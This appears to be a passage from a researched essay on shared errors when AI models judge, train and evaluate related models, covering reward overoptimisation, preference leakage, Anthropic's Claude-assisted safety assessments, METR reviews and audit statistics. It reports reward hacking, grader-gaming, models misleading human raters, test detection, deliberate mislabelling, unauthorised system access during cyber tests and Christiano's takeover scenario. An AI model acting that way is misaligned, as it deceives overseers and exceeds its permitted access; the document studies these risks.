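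Human notes also contain errors, so a hospital that rejects AI notes doesn't get accurate ones. If an AI scribe gives doctors time to listen, or writes a full note where a doctor would have written two hurried lines, the record may well improve. Togunwa and Platt accept that human notes are flawed, but argue that AI errors may be more uniform and harder to notice. They offer no measurements, but these are the right properties to measure, because the average quality of records doesn't show whether they are useful for correcting a model.

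A fair comparison of notes drafted by people and by AI would use real consultations and the notes that doctors signed. Reviewers who didn't know who had drafted each note would check it against a recording and list what it left out or invented, with results broken down by patient group. The hospital would then see whether the omissions occur in the notes of the same patients that its diagnostic model gets wrong. Notes with more omissions could be a better check on the model if those omissions were unrelated to its mistakes.

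The same care applies when a hospital compares an AI model with its own staff. Using AI-written notes to determine who was ill favours the model wherever it makes the same mistakes as the AI scribe that wrote them, and using the nurses' own notes favours the nurses. Emergency admissions over the following month would favour neither side much, but a small hospital might have too few to detect anything except a large difference.

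## Training and testing AI models with verdicts from similar models

AI developers have one model judge another's answers, use the verdicts to train the next version, and then rely partly on AI judges to decide whether that version is safe to release. An error the models share does more damage here than in a one-off check, because training can reward the mistake and make it more common. A hospital may also pass on an earlier model's mistakes by accident when it retrains its sepsis model on recent records.

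### How a verdict becomes a training signal

In reinforcement learning, a model tries something, receives a score called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. A program can compute the reward in chess but not for an essay or a piece of advice, so researchers used human judgments. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike, Brown and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which looked better. A second model, called a reward model, learned to predict their choices and then scored far more attempts than people could have watched. The raters also made mistakes, and one robot that should have grasped an object learned instead to hold its hand between the object and the camera, which looked like grasping.

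Anthropic replaced some of the human raters in 2022. The method that Bai, Kadavath, Kundu and colleagues describe in *Constitutional AI* includes these steps:

1. The model writes two answers to the same prompt.
2. An AI judge reads both, along with a written principle such as "choose the less harmful answer", and picks one.
3. A reward model learns to predict the judge's choices.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the original model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

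People still compared answers for helpfulness, and human raters judged the finished model. Some developers now skip the reward model and have an AI judge score each answer directly during training. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.6 with both human and AI feedback, according to the model's *System Card* (2026), a developer's report on its abilities and safety tests.

In early comparisons, AI feedback worked about as well as human feedback and cost much less. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) used AI feedback to train one summarisation model and human feedback to train another. Human raters compared each with a baseline model trained on reference summaries without either kind of feedback. They preferred the AI-feedback model to the baseline 71% of the time and the human-feedback model 73% of the time. These ratings came from people rather than from the AI judge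 that supplied the training feedback, so the gain over the baseline was real by human standards.

But training tests a judge much harder than occasional marking does. A model tries a great many answers, and training reinforces those with the highest scores, which include good answers and also answers that the judge overrates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the result in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They let a large reward model stand in for the truth, trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and used the smaller ones to pick the best of many answers. The true quality R of the chosen answers followed

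R(d) = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the selection has moved the answers from the model's usual ones, α is the initial rate of improvement, and β reflects how quickly the small reward model's mistakes take over. With α = 2 and β = 0.2, quality peaks at d = 5 and is back where it started at d = 10. The small reward model's own scores keep rising throughout, so a developer who watched only those would not know when to stop.

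### Whether the gains survive an independent test

A model can be trained on its own verdicts. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang, Cho and colleagues (2024) had a version of Llama 2 write several answers to each prompt, score them out of five, and train on the answers it scored highest and lowest. Its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% to 20.4% over three versions. However, GPT-4 Turbo was also the judge, and the average answer grew from 1,092 to 2,552 characters. AI judges often favour long answers, so it is hard to know how much of the gain a careful reader would have noticed.

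Mathematics allows a fairer test because the right answers don't depend on any model's opinion. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2025) had models answer each question many times and rewarded the most common answer. At first, accuracy improved about as much as in training with the correct answers. With longer training it collapsed, because the models had learned to give the same final answer to every question, which produces perfect agreement. Stopping early avoided the collapse, but a developer needs some questions with known answers to tell when to stop.

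A better score on an independent test doesn't prove that the verdicts used in training were informative. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its score on a mathematics test rose by 21.4 percentage points. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points, and rewards based on the model's own majority answers raised it by 27.1. Random rewards did little or nothing for models from other families. The researchers think training mostly brought out skills Qwen already had. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu and colleagues (2025) found signs that Qwen had already seen many of the test questions. Developers who tried self-rewarding only on Qwen could easily have credited the verdicts with most of the improvement.

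These results suggest that a model can learn something useful from its own verdicts, at least for a while and on tasks where its most common answer is usually right. They give little reason for confidence about open-ended work, where it is hard to tell when the gains stop.

Human feedback has the same weakness in a milder form. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong, Khan and colleagues (2024) trained a model on human approval and then gave people a few minutes to check its answers to reading questions. After the training, people accepted wrong answers 24 percentage points more often, although the model had not become more accurate. People are a more independent check than a similar model, but they can only reward answers that look right to them.

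There is less evidence from commercial training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a review of several hundred thousand of the model's training transcripts. In roughly 0.1% of training episodes, the model speculated about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the task's purpose. Sometimes it submitted an answer that its own reasoning had shown to be wrong. An analysis of its internal activity suggested that, in a small share of episodes, it also speculated about this without writing it down. Anthropic calls the trend concerning because the model may prioritise appearing to succeed over succeeding. But the company found less misleading behaviour overall than in earlier models.

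### Preference leakage

A judge model can favour a model it has never assessed before because the two are related through training data. Li, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) call this preference leakage. Many developers have a large model write the examples that a smaller "student" model learns from, and then use a large model to judge the student. If the same large model does both, the student has learned the judge's habits.

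In *Preference Leakage*, the researchers trained students on answers written by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3, and had the same three models judge them. For each student they calculated

excess = (win rate from its own teacher − average win rate) / average win rate

where the average is over the student's own teacher and the other student's teacher. The leakage score is the mean excess of the two students in a pair. If each student wins 60% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other one does, the score is 20%.

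The leakage score averaged about 24% with students of GPT-4o and Gemini. It fell to about 9% when the judge was only closely related to the teacher, and to about 3% when it was a more distant member of the same family. There was almost no leakage between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. Leakage also increased with the share of AI-written examples in a student's training data.

The judges were poor at recognising their own students' answers, so hiding the students' names would not have solved the problem. Familiar style is a more likely cause, as it is for much of the self-preference described earlier. The score compares the judges only with each other, so it can't show which was closer to the truth.

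A team can avoid the most obvious kind of leakage by choosing a test judge unrelated to the model that wrote its training data. This can be difficult because developers don't always disclose where their data came from, and many models are trained on examples from the same few popular models.

Filtering training data may not stop a model from passing its preferences to a similar model. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le, Chua and colleagues (2025) made a model favour owls and had it write lists of numbers. The lists contained no mentions of owls for a judge to remove, but a second copy of the original model, trained on them, named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. The preference generally transferred only when the two models shared a base model.

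### An illustration of how a common bias persists

A judge may also change over time, for example if a developer builds each new judge from the latest version of the model it assesses. The following equations illustrate what could then happen, but they are not a measured result.

Let b be the producing model's bias and a the assessing model's. For the appliance maker's letters, the bias could be the number of injury reports per hundred that a model wrongly reads as property damage. A share w of the training feedback is independent, such as phone calls to customers, and has no bias. The rest comes from the assessing model. After each round of training,

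b′ = b − η[b − (1 − w)a]

a′ = a + λ(b − a)

In the first equation, the producing model moves towards the average feedback it receives, at speed η. In the second, the assessing model moves towards the producing model, at speed λ.

If the assessor never changes (λ = 0), b settles at (1 − w)a. For example, if the assessor misreads 10 of every 100 reports and 10% of the feedback is independent, the producing model ends up misreading 9 of every 100. The independent feedback has little effect because the other 90% comes from the fixed assessor and keeps reinforcing its errors.

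If the assessor also learns from the producer and there is no independent feedback (w = 0), λb + ηa stays constant because the weighted changes in the two models' biases cancel. For example, with η = λ = 0.5, if the producer starts by misreading 6 reports and the assessor 2, both misread 4 after the first round and in every later round. A manager who counts disagreements would think the problem had disappeared, even though both models are still biased and the assessor, initially the better of the two, has become worse.

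Any independent feedback at all breaks this deadlock, but the speed depends heavily on how much there is. With the same values of η and λ, a bias that both models share shrinks as follows:

| Share of independent feedback (w) | Rounds for the shared bias to halve |
|---|---|
| 0% | Never |
| 1% | About 276 |
| 10% | About 27 |
| 50% | About 4 |
| 100% | 1 for the producing model (the assessing model lags behind) |

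For a small share w, the number of rounds is roughly 2.8/w, or about 28 rounds at 10%. A developer that releases a few versions a year would need several years to complete that many.

Retraining the assessor helps once some feedback is independent. A fixed assessor would keep the bias near its own level forever, whereas an assessor that follows the producer gradually moves towards the truth with it. But the equations treat bias as a single number and leave out training's tendency to push the producer towards answers that the assessor overrates. They also assume that independent feedback reaches every kind of mistake. If customers whose injuries the model overlooked never get a phone call, w is zero for those letters.

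Research on training data provides a loose parallel. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a series of language models, each on text written by the previous one, and the models' quality declined. Keeping 10% of the original human text in each round made the decline much smaller. The experiment used text rather than verdicts, so it doesn't confirm the figures in the table.

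### A model that helped debug its own tests

The same dependence can affect the tests that developers run before release. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 extensively, through its coding tool Claude Code, to debug the software that was evaluating the model, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. Anthropic disclosed this and warned that a misaligned model, one with goals its developer didn't intend, could influence the measurement of its own abilities.

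Anthropic thought the risk was small because it considers dangerous, coherent goals unlikely in models trained with its current methods, and because it found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. Critics replied that the second reason is circular, since Opus 4.6 had helped run the evaluation process that produced this finding.

The objection is partly right, but it overstates how much depended on the model. Anthropic also obtained tests from the UK AI Security Institute and other outside organisations. One of them, Apollo Research, couldn't reach a conclusion about the model's alignment because the model so often seemed to detect that it was being tested. The outside tests therefore provide some independent evidence, but less than the list of testers suggests.

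Both sides concentrate on deliberate interference, but an honest model could also distort its own evaluation by making the same mistake twice. For example, a test might check whether a model applies a "within 30 days" rule correctly. A model that wrongly reads the rule as excluding day 30 would fail the test, and the same misreading could then lead it to conclude that the expected answer is wrong and change it. A person who read the change carefully might catch the error, but Anthropic warns that hurried teams may accept changes they don't fully understand.

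Anthropic did rely mainly on people for one important judgment. Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the company's preset limits on automated tests of its ability to do AI research, so those tests could no longer rule out a dangerous level of skill. Anthropic used staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model, with existing or expected tools, could fully replace an entry-level researcher. Their opinions didn't pass through the evaluation software, but the sample was small, and everyone in it worked for the company, whose release of the model depended on the answer.

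### Claude models as the assessors of Claude

Related models did much of the safety assessment of Claude Opus 4.8. Its predecessor, Opus 4.7, summarised the transcripts from Opus 4.8's training and helped pick out any that looked surprising. Researchers read these summaries and some of the transcripts. If Opus 4.7 overlooked a kind of bad behaviour, its summary probably left that behaviour out, so anyone relying on the summary could have missed it too.

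The largest behavioural test, which Anthropic calls an automated behavioural audit, consisted of about 2,600 sessions. In each one, an investigator model acted out a scenario from a largely handwritten list, playing the other people involved and trying to draw out bad behaviour. A separate judge model then scored the result. The investigator was one of two Claude models, either Mythos Preview, which is more capable than Opus 4.8, or a version of Opus 4.7 without the usual safeguards. Their results generally agreed, and swapping one for the other never reversed a significant difference between two tested models.

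Critics object that agreement between such similar models may show only that the model family is consistent. Anthropic accepts that scores from Opus 4.7 may carry its biases, and separately tested whether the judge favoured work labelled as Claude's. The critics point out that this test can't detect shared errors.

Replacing the investigators with models from another developer would probably help less than the critics hope. In the studies of judging panels described earlier, errors overlapped nearly as much across model families as within them. The human part of the assessment matters more. Anthropic's staff read hundreds or thousands of transcripts and spent over a hundred hours on the assessment, and the UK AI Security Institute and Andon Labs ran their own tests.

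Anthropic also kept its tests separate from its training, with different prompts and scenarios. This prevents a model from doing well just because it has practised on the test cases. It doesn't guarantee a different standard of judgment, because different prompts can draw on the same misconceptions in the model that reads them. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game companies' alignment benchmarks.

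The investigators also wrote the other people's messages and the results of simulated tools. Opus 4.8 easily distinguished fully simulated sessions from real ones, and Anthropic suspects that it recognised them by subtle habits of AI prose. If the model behaves better when a situation looks artificial, these sessions will overstate how well it behaves in real use. The model had much more difficulty recognising test sessions that continued real work.

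Anthropic then asked Mythos Preview to compare a near-final draft of the assessment with the company's internal discussions. Mythos Preview called the draft "broadly accurate and candid" and found no false statements in it. It also identified real gaps, and Anthropic agreed. One was the lack of any test of whether the model behaves well in training only to influence how training changes it. But when Anthropic didn't tell Mythos Preview to avoid earlier reviews, it found its own review of the previous system card and produced a very similar one. A review that closely repeats an earlier one adds little evidence.

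Some AI judges may agree with a model's account of itself where people don't. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compared 25 models' descriptions of their own behaviour with ratings of what they wrote in ordinary conversations. Three AI judges, none of which rated models from its own developer, rated 2,500 replies, and 151 people rated a sample of them. For responsiveness, which includes adapting to the user and engaging with the request, the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the AI ratings but only 0.18 with the human ones.

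This finding concerns only one of five traits, responsiveness, and the difference was only just significant (p = 0.04). If there were no real difference on any trait, five independent tests would still produce at least one significant result about 23% of the time. Human ratings were also noisier, although correcting for noise raised their correlation only to 0.26. Averaged across the traits, people and AI judges agreed fairly well (0.51). Contreras describes the pattern as suggestive rather than established. If it is real, a developer that used AI judges to check a model's description of itself could get confirmation that people would not support, even if the judges came from other companies.

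Deliberate mislabelling is a different risk from shared error, because the model could have labelled the material correctly. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe simulations in which AI agents mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened afterwards. Both risks arise when a developer accepts a model's labels without checking any of them independently.

### What outside reviewers could check

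Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the company's models as a group and includes Claude's review of the company's risk assessment. In October, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section on misalignment (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*).

The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause it, not because training or safeguards had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples in the report's non-public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

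The disagreement about reasons matters more than the agreement about risk, because limits on ability disappear as models improve. If Anthropic's tests can't detect misalignment, its next report could look just as reassuring even when the risk is higher.

METR's independence was also limited. The review was "relatively lightweight" and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so the reviewers could question its reasoning but not look for incidents missing from it. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions.

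METR had far more access for two pieces it published in November. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. The public can't check much of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it redacted information that could help its competitors.

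An outside review can also expose mistakes before the reviewers reach a conclusion. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. An AI-run search of about 141,000 transcripts had found them. While gathering material for METR in August, staff found transcripts that the search had missed, and these contained a fourth case, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. This shows that the search was incomplete, but not necessarily that the models shared an error. In all four cases the tests' designers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, so the cases are also weak evidence about its goals.

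Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much larger search that followed. It covered about 481 million transcripts, and Claude read the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. The search found the four known cases again and no others as serious. That is encouraging, but finding four known cases is a weak test. A search that misses 30% of incidents would still find all four about a quarter of the time. The search might also do better on these four than on unknown incidents, since those may be the kind that Claude doesn't recognise.

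### Christiano's story about automated checks

Paul Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) describes where reliance on such checks might lead. "Outer" refers to the goal that developers train a system towards. In the story, AI systems cause trouble by doing what training rewarded, which was producing results that looked good.

Companies let AI systems run factories, design machines and manage investments because it pays. People soon can't follow the details, so they rely on automated checks, and later on more automation to check those checks. When they find a failure, they retrain the systems and add new checks, which mostly removes the failures they can see. Competition makes it hard to slow down. Eventually the systems control the sensors and records people use to see what is going on, and everything appears fine while people lose control.

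The evidence supports the beginning of the story much better than the end:

| Step in the story | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI takes over work because it is cheap and useful | Strong, especially in software |
| AI checks the work because people can't keep up | Strong: OpenAI's code reviewer is the same model that writes the code |
| AI checks the checks | Some: Mythos Preview reviewed an assessment that other Claude models had helped to carry out, though people reviewed it too |
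| Correction teaches systems to look good instead of being good | Mixed: self-training can collapse this way, and Opus 4.8 sometimes reasoned about its graders, but its measured honesty improved |
| Records stop reflecting reality and people lose control | None on anything like this scale |

The last step requires all the independent evidence to fail together, which hasn't happened so far. Mathematics problems have answers that no judge can change, and preparing evidence for an outside evaluator revealed a missed incident. The systems Christiano describes are far more capable than the ones METR reviewed, so the reviewed systems' good behaviour so far is weak evidence about the ending he describes. METR's main reason for calling the risk low would no longer apply to Christiano's systems.

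People who disagree about the story mostly disagree about the fourth step. Anthropic reports that, in a dedicated test, Opus 4.8 misrepresented its own coding work about a fifth as often as Mythos Preview did. Optimists can reasonably take this as evidence that developers find bad behaviour and train it away, but pessimists would expect the same result if training had taught the model what its judges overlook. More verdicts from similar judges can't settle the disagreement, but people could check a random sample of the coding sessions against the files and logs to see whether honesty had improved as much as reported.

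## Restoring correction with independent evidence

An organisation can restore correction without independent evidence about every case. The appliance maker could let two models go through a million letters and still learn how often both miss an injury, by phoning a few dozen customers, or a few thousand if such misses are rare. The calls help only if the models' mistakes can't influence them. Four questions test this for any signal about how work turned out:

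1. Did the result arise without a similar model's judgment? A bad burn sends a customer to hospital whatever a model makes of the letter.
2. Did someone record it without a similar model's judgment? A hospital bill meets this condition, and the producing model's one-line summary of the letter doesn't.
3. Did someone choose the cases for checking regardless of the verdict? Phoning only the customers whose letters got a yes would never reveal a missed injury.
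4. Did someone fix the standard beforehand? If staff decide after the call whether "a sore hand" counts as an injury, they may decide in the model's favour.

A signal can do very well on three of these and still let many errors through because of the other.

### A proof checker and the statement it checks

Lean is a program that checks mathematical proofs written in its own formal language. If Lean accepts an AI-written proof, the proof is correct, because Lean applies fixed rules to every step and doesn't rely on a model's judgment. It also checks every proof it receives, not just doubtful ones. But Lean only establishes that the proof proves the formal statement. Someone has to translate the original problem into that statement, and if the model that writes the proof also does the translation, nobody has fixed beforehand what the proof must establish.

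igorrivin (2026), in *From 67% to 97%*, reports what happened when Aristotle, a theorem prover from the company Harmonic, worked on 823 problems from a classic analysis textbook. It produced complete, machine-checked proofs for 97.6% of them, but only 67.3% of the formal statements matched the problem. In about a third of cases, Aristotle had proved a different theorem.

*Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a collection of open problems written in Lean, lists slips as small as a missing bracket, along with wrong quantifiers and forgotten conditions. A formula that looks right on paper can also mean something else in Lean, where the natural numbers include 0 and subtraction among them stops at 0, so that 3 − 5 = 0. Sometimes the error is in the original problem. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), an audit of Lean test problems, has a category for problems that were ambiguous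 or false before anyone translated them.

If an AI judge checks the translation, shared error becomes possible again. In *Magenta* (2026), Lean accepted about two-thirds of the AI-written statements of 30 competition problems as well formed, and an AI judge then rejected 67% of those. The judge can be wrong too, so this figure isn't an error rate. *AI4SLT* (2026), a project to formalise the theory of statistical learning, found three false statements that had survived several rounds of AI self-checks. The failed proofs were a warning sign. The agent could never complete them in Lean, and it kept restructuring them more and more aggressively until a person constructed counterexamples. The paper recommends that people review every statement before a model tries to prove it, and that they check the statement again if the proof repeatedly fails.

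A misstatement that happens to be true gives no such warning, and may be easier to prove than the intended result. This happened to a lemma (an intermediate result) in a project discussed on the Lean community's message board. The person who approved a corrected version pointed out that an AI tool may not notice when something is suspiciously easy. They also expected the mistake to be discovered when another part of the project needed the lemma. A project's final theorem lacks this protection because no later step depends on it.

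The remedy takes fairly little work, since a person can read one statement much faster than thousands of lines of proof. A benchmark from Epoch AI states each conjecture in Lean first, and a model must then prove either the conjecture or its negation. In a case that the Lean community (2025) discussed, ChatGPT wrote nearly all of a long proof, but the statement it proved was already in the *Formal Conjectures* collection. The statement could still have been wrong, but the model could not have changed it to make it provable.

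### Human labels that come from AI

Many researchers and companies buy human labels from crowd workers, who do small online tasks for a fee. These labels may not be independent of AI, because workers can save time by asking a chatbot. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts. Using keystroke logs and a classifier trained to recognise ChatGPT's style, they estimated that the workers had used AI for 33% to 46% of the 46 summaries. A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), estimated the rate at about 30%. Asking workers not to use AI and making it harder to use, for example by disabling copy and paste, roughly halved that rate.

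Newer estimates vary widely. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people in the summer of 2025 and found AI use ranging from under 10% on the platform Prolific to over 80% on Mechanical Turk. They had to infer AI use from signs such as pasted text and couldn't confirm any individual case.

The most direct and most reassuring evidence comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), which compared the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with 712,930 of their submissions. Although 68% of workers had used ChatGPT on a submission at least once, it contributed to only 1% of submissions, and 5% of workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. The true share of assisted submissions on Prolific could be higher, because most of the workers also used other chatbots, or lower, because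 the study only included people who used ChatGPT every week. The study used an AI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to classify submissions as assisted or not, and compared its classifications with human annotations of 100 submissions.

In that study, more than half of the AI-assisted submissions included choices, ratings or exact answers, the form most labels take. This is a concern for anyone buying labels because Prolific's AI detector screens only open-ended answers. Researchers also paid for 99.6% of assisted submissions, including all 60 in which the instructions clearly prohibited AI and a payment decision was on record, so buyers evidently don't notice the AI use.

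The damage depends on what share of the labels used to check the marks come from a model that makes exactly the same mistakes. Suppose 5.2% of the marks are wrong. If 1% of the labels come from such a model, the measured error rate hardly changes. If a third do, the measured rate falls to about 3.5%, and if 80% do, it falls to about 1%.

AI judges may be among the systems affected. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowd workers. The researchers most often collected these answers to evaluate the output of AI models. Of the 44 who had noticed AI-written answers, six kept them in the data without special treatment.

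Showing raters an AI's suggestions can also contaminate their labels. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 people label the themes in quotes from community discussions, with or without suggestions from a model. People who saw the suggestions chose labels closer to the model's, so the model scored higher when tested against those labels. Seeing suggestions made people more confident but no faster, so hiding the suggestions would not have slowed them down in this task.

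Sometimes the labels themselves come from a model. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), human experts scored 15 of the 54 items in a test of code quality, and a model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39. The paper states that its agreement figures therefore mostly measure agreement with a model.

### Random audits of agreed cases

Once the company has a source of truth it trusts, it has to decide which letters to check. Checking only the letters on which the two models disagree would miss every shared error, because both models give the same answer on those letters. If each model is wrong on 10% of letters and the error correlation is 0.4, phoning the customers behind all 108 disagreements in a thousand letters would correct 54 marks and find none of the 46 shared errors.

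To find shared errors, staff have to draw letters at random from the 892 on which the models agree. About 5.2% of those have the wrong mark. If a share r of the agreed letters are wrong, the chance that n random checks find at least one is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

Setting this to 95% gives n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − r), or roughly 3/r when r is small:

| Wrong marks among agreed letters | Checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
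|---|---|
| 5.2% | 57 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The number of checks needed hardly depends on how many letters the company receives, so a firm with a million letters needs about as many as one with fifty thousand. Thirty-two checks would be enough at the 9.1% error rate that *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* found among unanimous verdicts.

Finding an error is much easier than measuring how common such errors are. If staff found three wrong marks in 57 checks, the true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 15%. Estimating a rate near 5% to within one percentage point would take about 1,900 checks. It is also easy to read too much into a set of checks that finds no errors. If 2% of the agreed marks were wrong, 57 checks would still find no errors about a third of the time.

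A company that wants to fix errors rather than count them can do better than checking claims at random. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector that uses two models' internal activity to rank the claims both accept by how likely each is to be a shared error. On the kinds of data it was trained on, 31% to 48% of the claims in its top tenth were shared errors, compared with 5% to 18% of claims picked at random. Its AUROC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) fell from 0.82 on familiar data to about 0.65 on unfamiliar data.

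The detector is trained on known shared errors, so someone has to check a random sample of letters first. The error rate among the letters it ranks as most suspicious doesn't show the rate among all letters. A sensible audit would therefore check some of the suspicious letters and also a random sample to measure the overall rate.

### Correcting an average with a small sample

Random checks can also correct the figures that a company calculates from AI verdicts. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluation systems either treat these verdicts as the truth or adjust them by rules of thumb. A more principled method is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed from older techniques in survey sampling. It averages the AI verdicts over all the cases, then adds the average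 difference between human and AI verdicts in a random sample:

estimate = (1/N) Σ f(all cases) + (1/n) Σ (Y − f)(sampled cases)

Here f is the AI verdict and Y the human one, N is the number of cases with only an AI verdict, and n is the number with both. The variance of the estimate is

Var(f)/N + Var(Y − f)/n

and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 times the square root of this on either side.

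Suppose the company wants to know what share of the producing model's marks are right. Both models are wrong on 10% of letters, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. The assessing model accepts 96.4% of 100,000 marks. Staff then phone another 1,000 customers at random and find that the assessing model accepted 82 wrong marks and rejected 18 right ones, so it overstated the share of right marks by 6.4 percentage points. Subtracting this from 96.4% gives the true figure of 90%, give or take 1.9 points.

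The method works however bad the AI verdicts are, but it needs a random sample, accurate human checks, and a model that hasn't learned from the sampled cases. If staff phoned only customers whose letters the models disagreed on, about half of the rejected marks would turn out to be right. The correction would then be +50 points, which would raise the estimate to an impossible 146%. Even with a proper sample, the method corrects only the average and doesn't show which of the 100,000 marks are wrong.

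### How few human labels an AI judge saves

In this example the AI verdicts save no work. The 1,000 phone calls alone would have given the same estimate with a slightly smaller margin of error, because the verdicts add more noise than information. A refined version of the method avoids this by giving the verdicts less weight when they are uninformative.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on how many human labels the best such method can save. Let r be the correlation between the human and AI verdicts on whether each answer is right. Adding the AI verdicts can make the human sample as useful as one up to 1/(1 − r²) times its size. If the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the assessed model's answers are, the judge makes at least as many mistakes as there are errors to count, and r² can't exceed one half. A judge no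 better than the model it assesses therefore saves at most half of the human labels, however many verdicts it gives.

Shared errors reduce the saving further. For two models that are each wrong on 10% of letters, the formula gives a maximum saving of 39% of the phone calls if their errors are independent, 22% if the error correlation is 0.4, and 7% if it is 0.8.

When Dorner and colleagues tested AI judges on exam questions and chatbot answers, the judges usually saved less than half of the labels, and often far less. The main exceptions were leading models judging much weaker ones. The limit rises as the judge improves, so a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the assessed model could save up to three-quarters of the labels. The limit doesn't hold where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, as with a completed Sudoku. It does apply to any substitute for the correct labels,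 including those from crowd workers who are less accurate than the model they are judging.

Developers who skip the correction can misjudge which model is best, as well as the size of an improvement. Suppose several models answer yes/no questions, and each is right wherever the judge is right and also on some questions that the judge gets wrong. The judge marks those extra right answers wrong, so it will rank the best model last.

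### A check that needs no labels

Gorbett and colleagues also devised a way to prove, without knowing any right answers, that two models share errors. It uses pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so if both models accept both claims, they have accepted the same falsehood. The rate at which this happens is a lower bound on the rate of shared errors.

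In the researchers' example, two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of those ten, both also accept the true claim, so the check detects those six errors and misses the other four.

On reading questions, sentence comparisons and film reviews, 8% to 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false, after the researchers adjusted for the models' tendency to say yes. Without any labels, the check certified that at least 2% to 11% were false. Proof that at least one in ten accepted claims is false would be useful to a company with no ground truth.

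The check misses consistent errors, in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. For example, two models that take "left a mark" to mean a stain will reject the claim that the letter reports an injury and accept the claim that it reports none. Training a model to be consistent therefore weakens the check without making the model right. When the researchers read the models' judgments with classifiers trained on both claims of each pair, the check caught only 5% to 39% of the shared errors on the same three kinds of material. The check also needs claims that are exact opposites, because a badly written pair could make it detect an error that doesn't exist. A positive result is informative, but a low one doesn't show that the models share few errors.

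### Planted errors

Another way to test an assessor is to plant errors in the work it checks. The company could take 100 letters from customers with confirmed injuries, change the marks to "no", and mix the letters in with the rest. If the assessing model rejects 95 of those marks, it has caught 95% of the planted errors. The test is quick, it works on human assessors too, and the company knows the answers in advance.

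Planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones, which is a weakness of this method. Suppose the assessing model catches 95% of wrong marks on letters that use a plain word such as "burn", but only 20% on letters that describe the injury indirectly. Staff will probably plant errors in plain letters, because those are the injuries they know about. The producing model rarely gets plain letters wrong, so perhaps 80% of its real errors are on indirect ones. The assessor would then catch 95% of the planted errors but only 35% of the real ones. The gap could be wider still if a language model writes the planted errors, since it can't plant a mistake it doesn't recognise.

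Online surveys have long used planted questions to catch careless workers, but these can miss people who read the questions and defer to an AI model. Schroeder and colleagues included questions on which nearly everyone in an earlier exercise had agreed. People failed 11.6% of them, with no significant difference between those who saw AI suggestions and those who didn't, even though the suggestions had clearly shifted the labels on ordinary questions. Chatbots also pass typical attention checks, as Xu and Malkin point out, arguably more reliably than people do.

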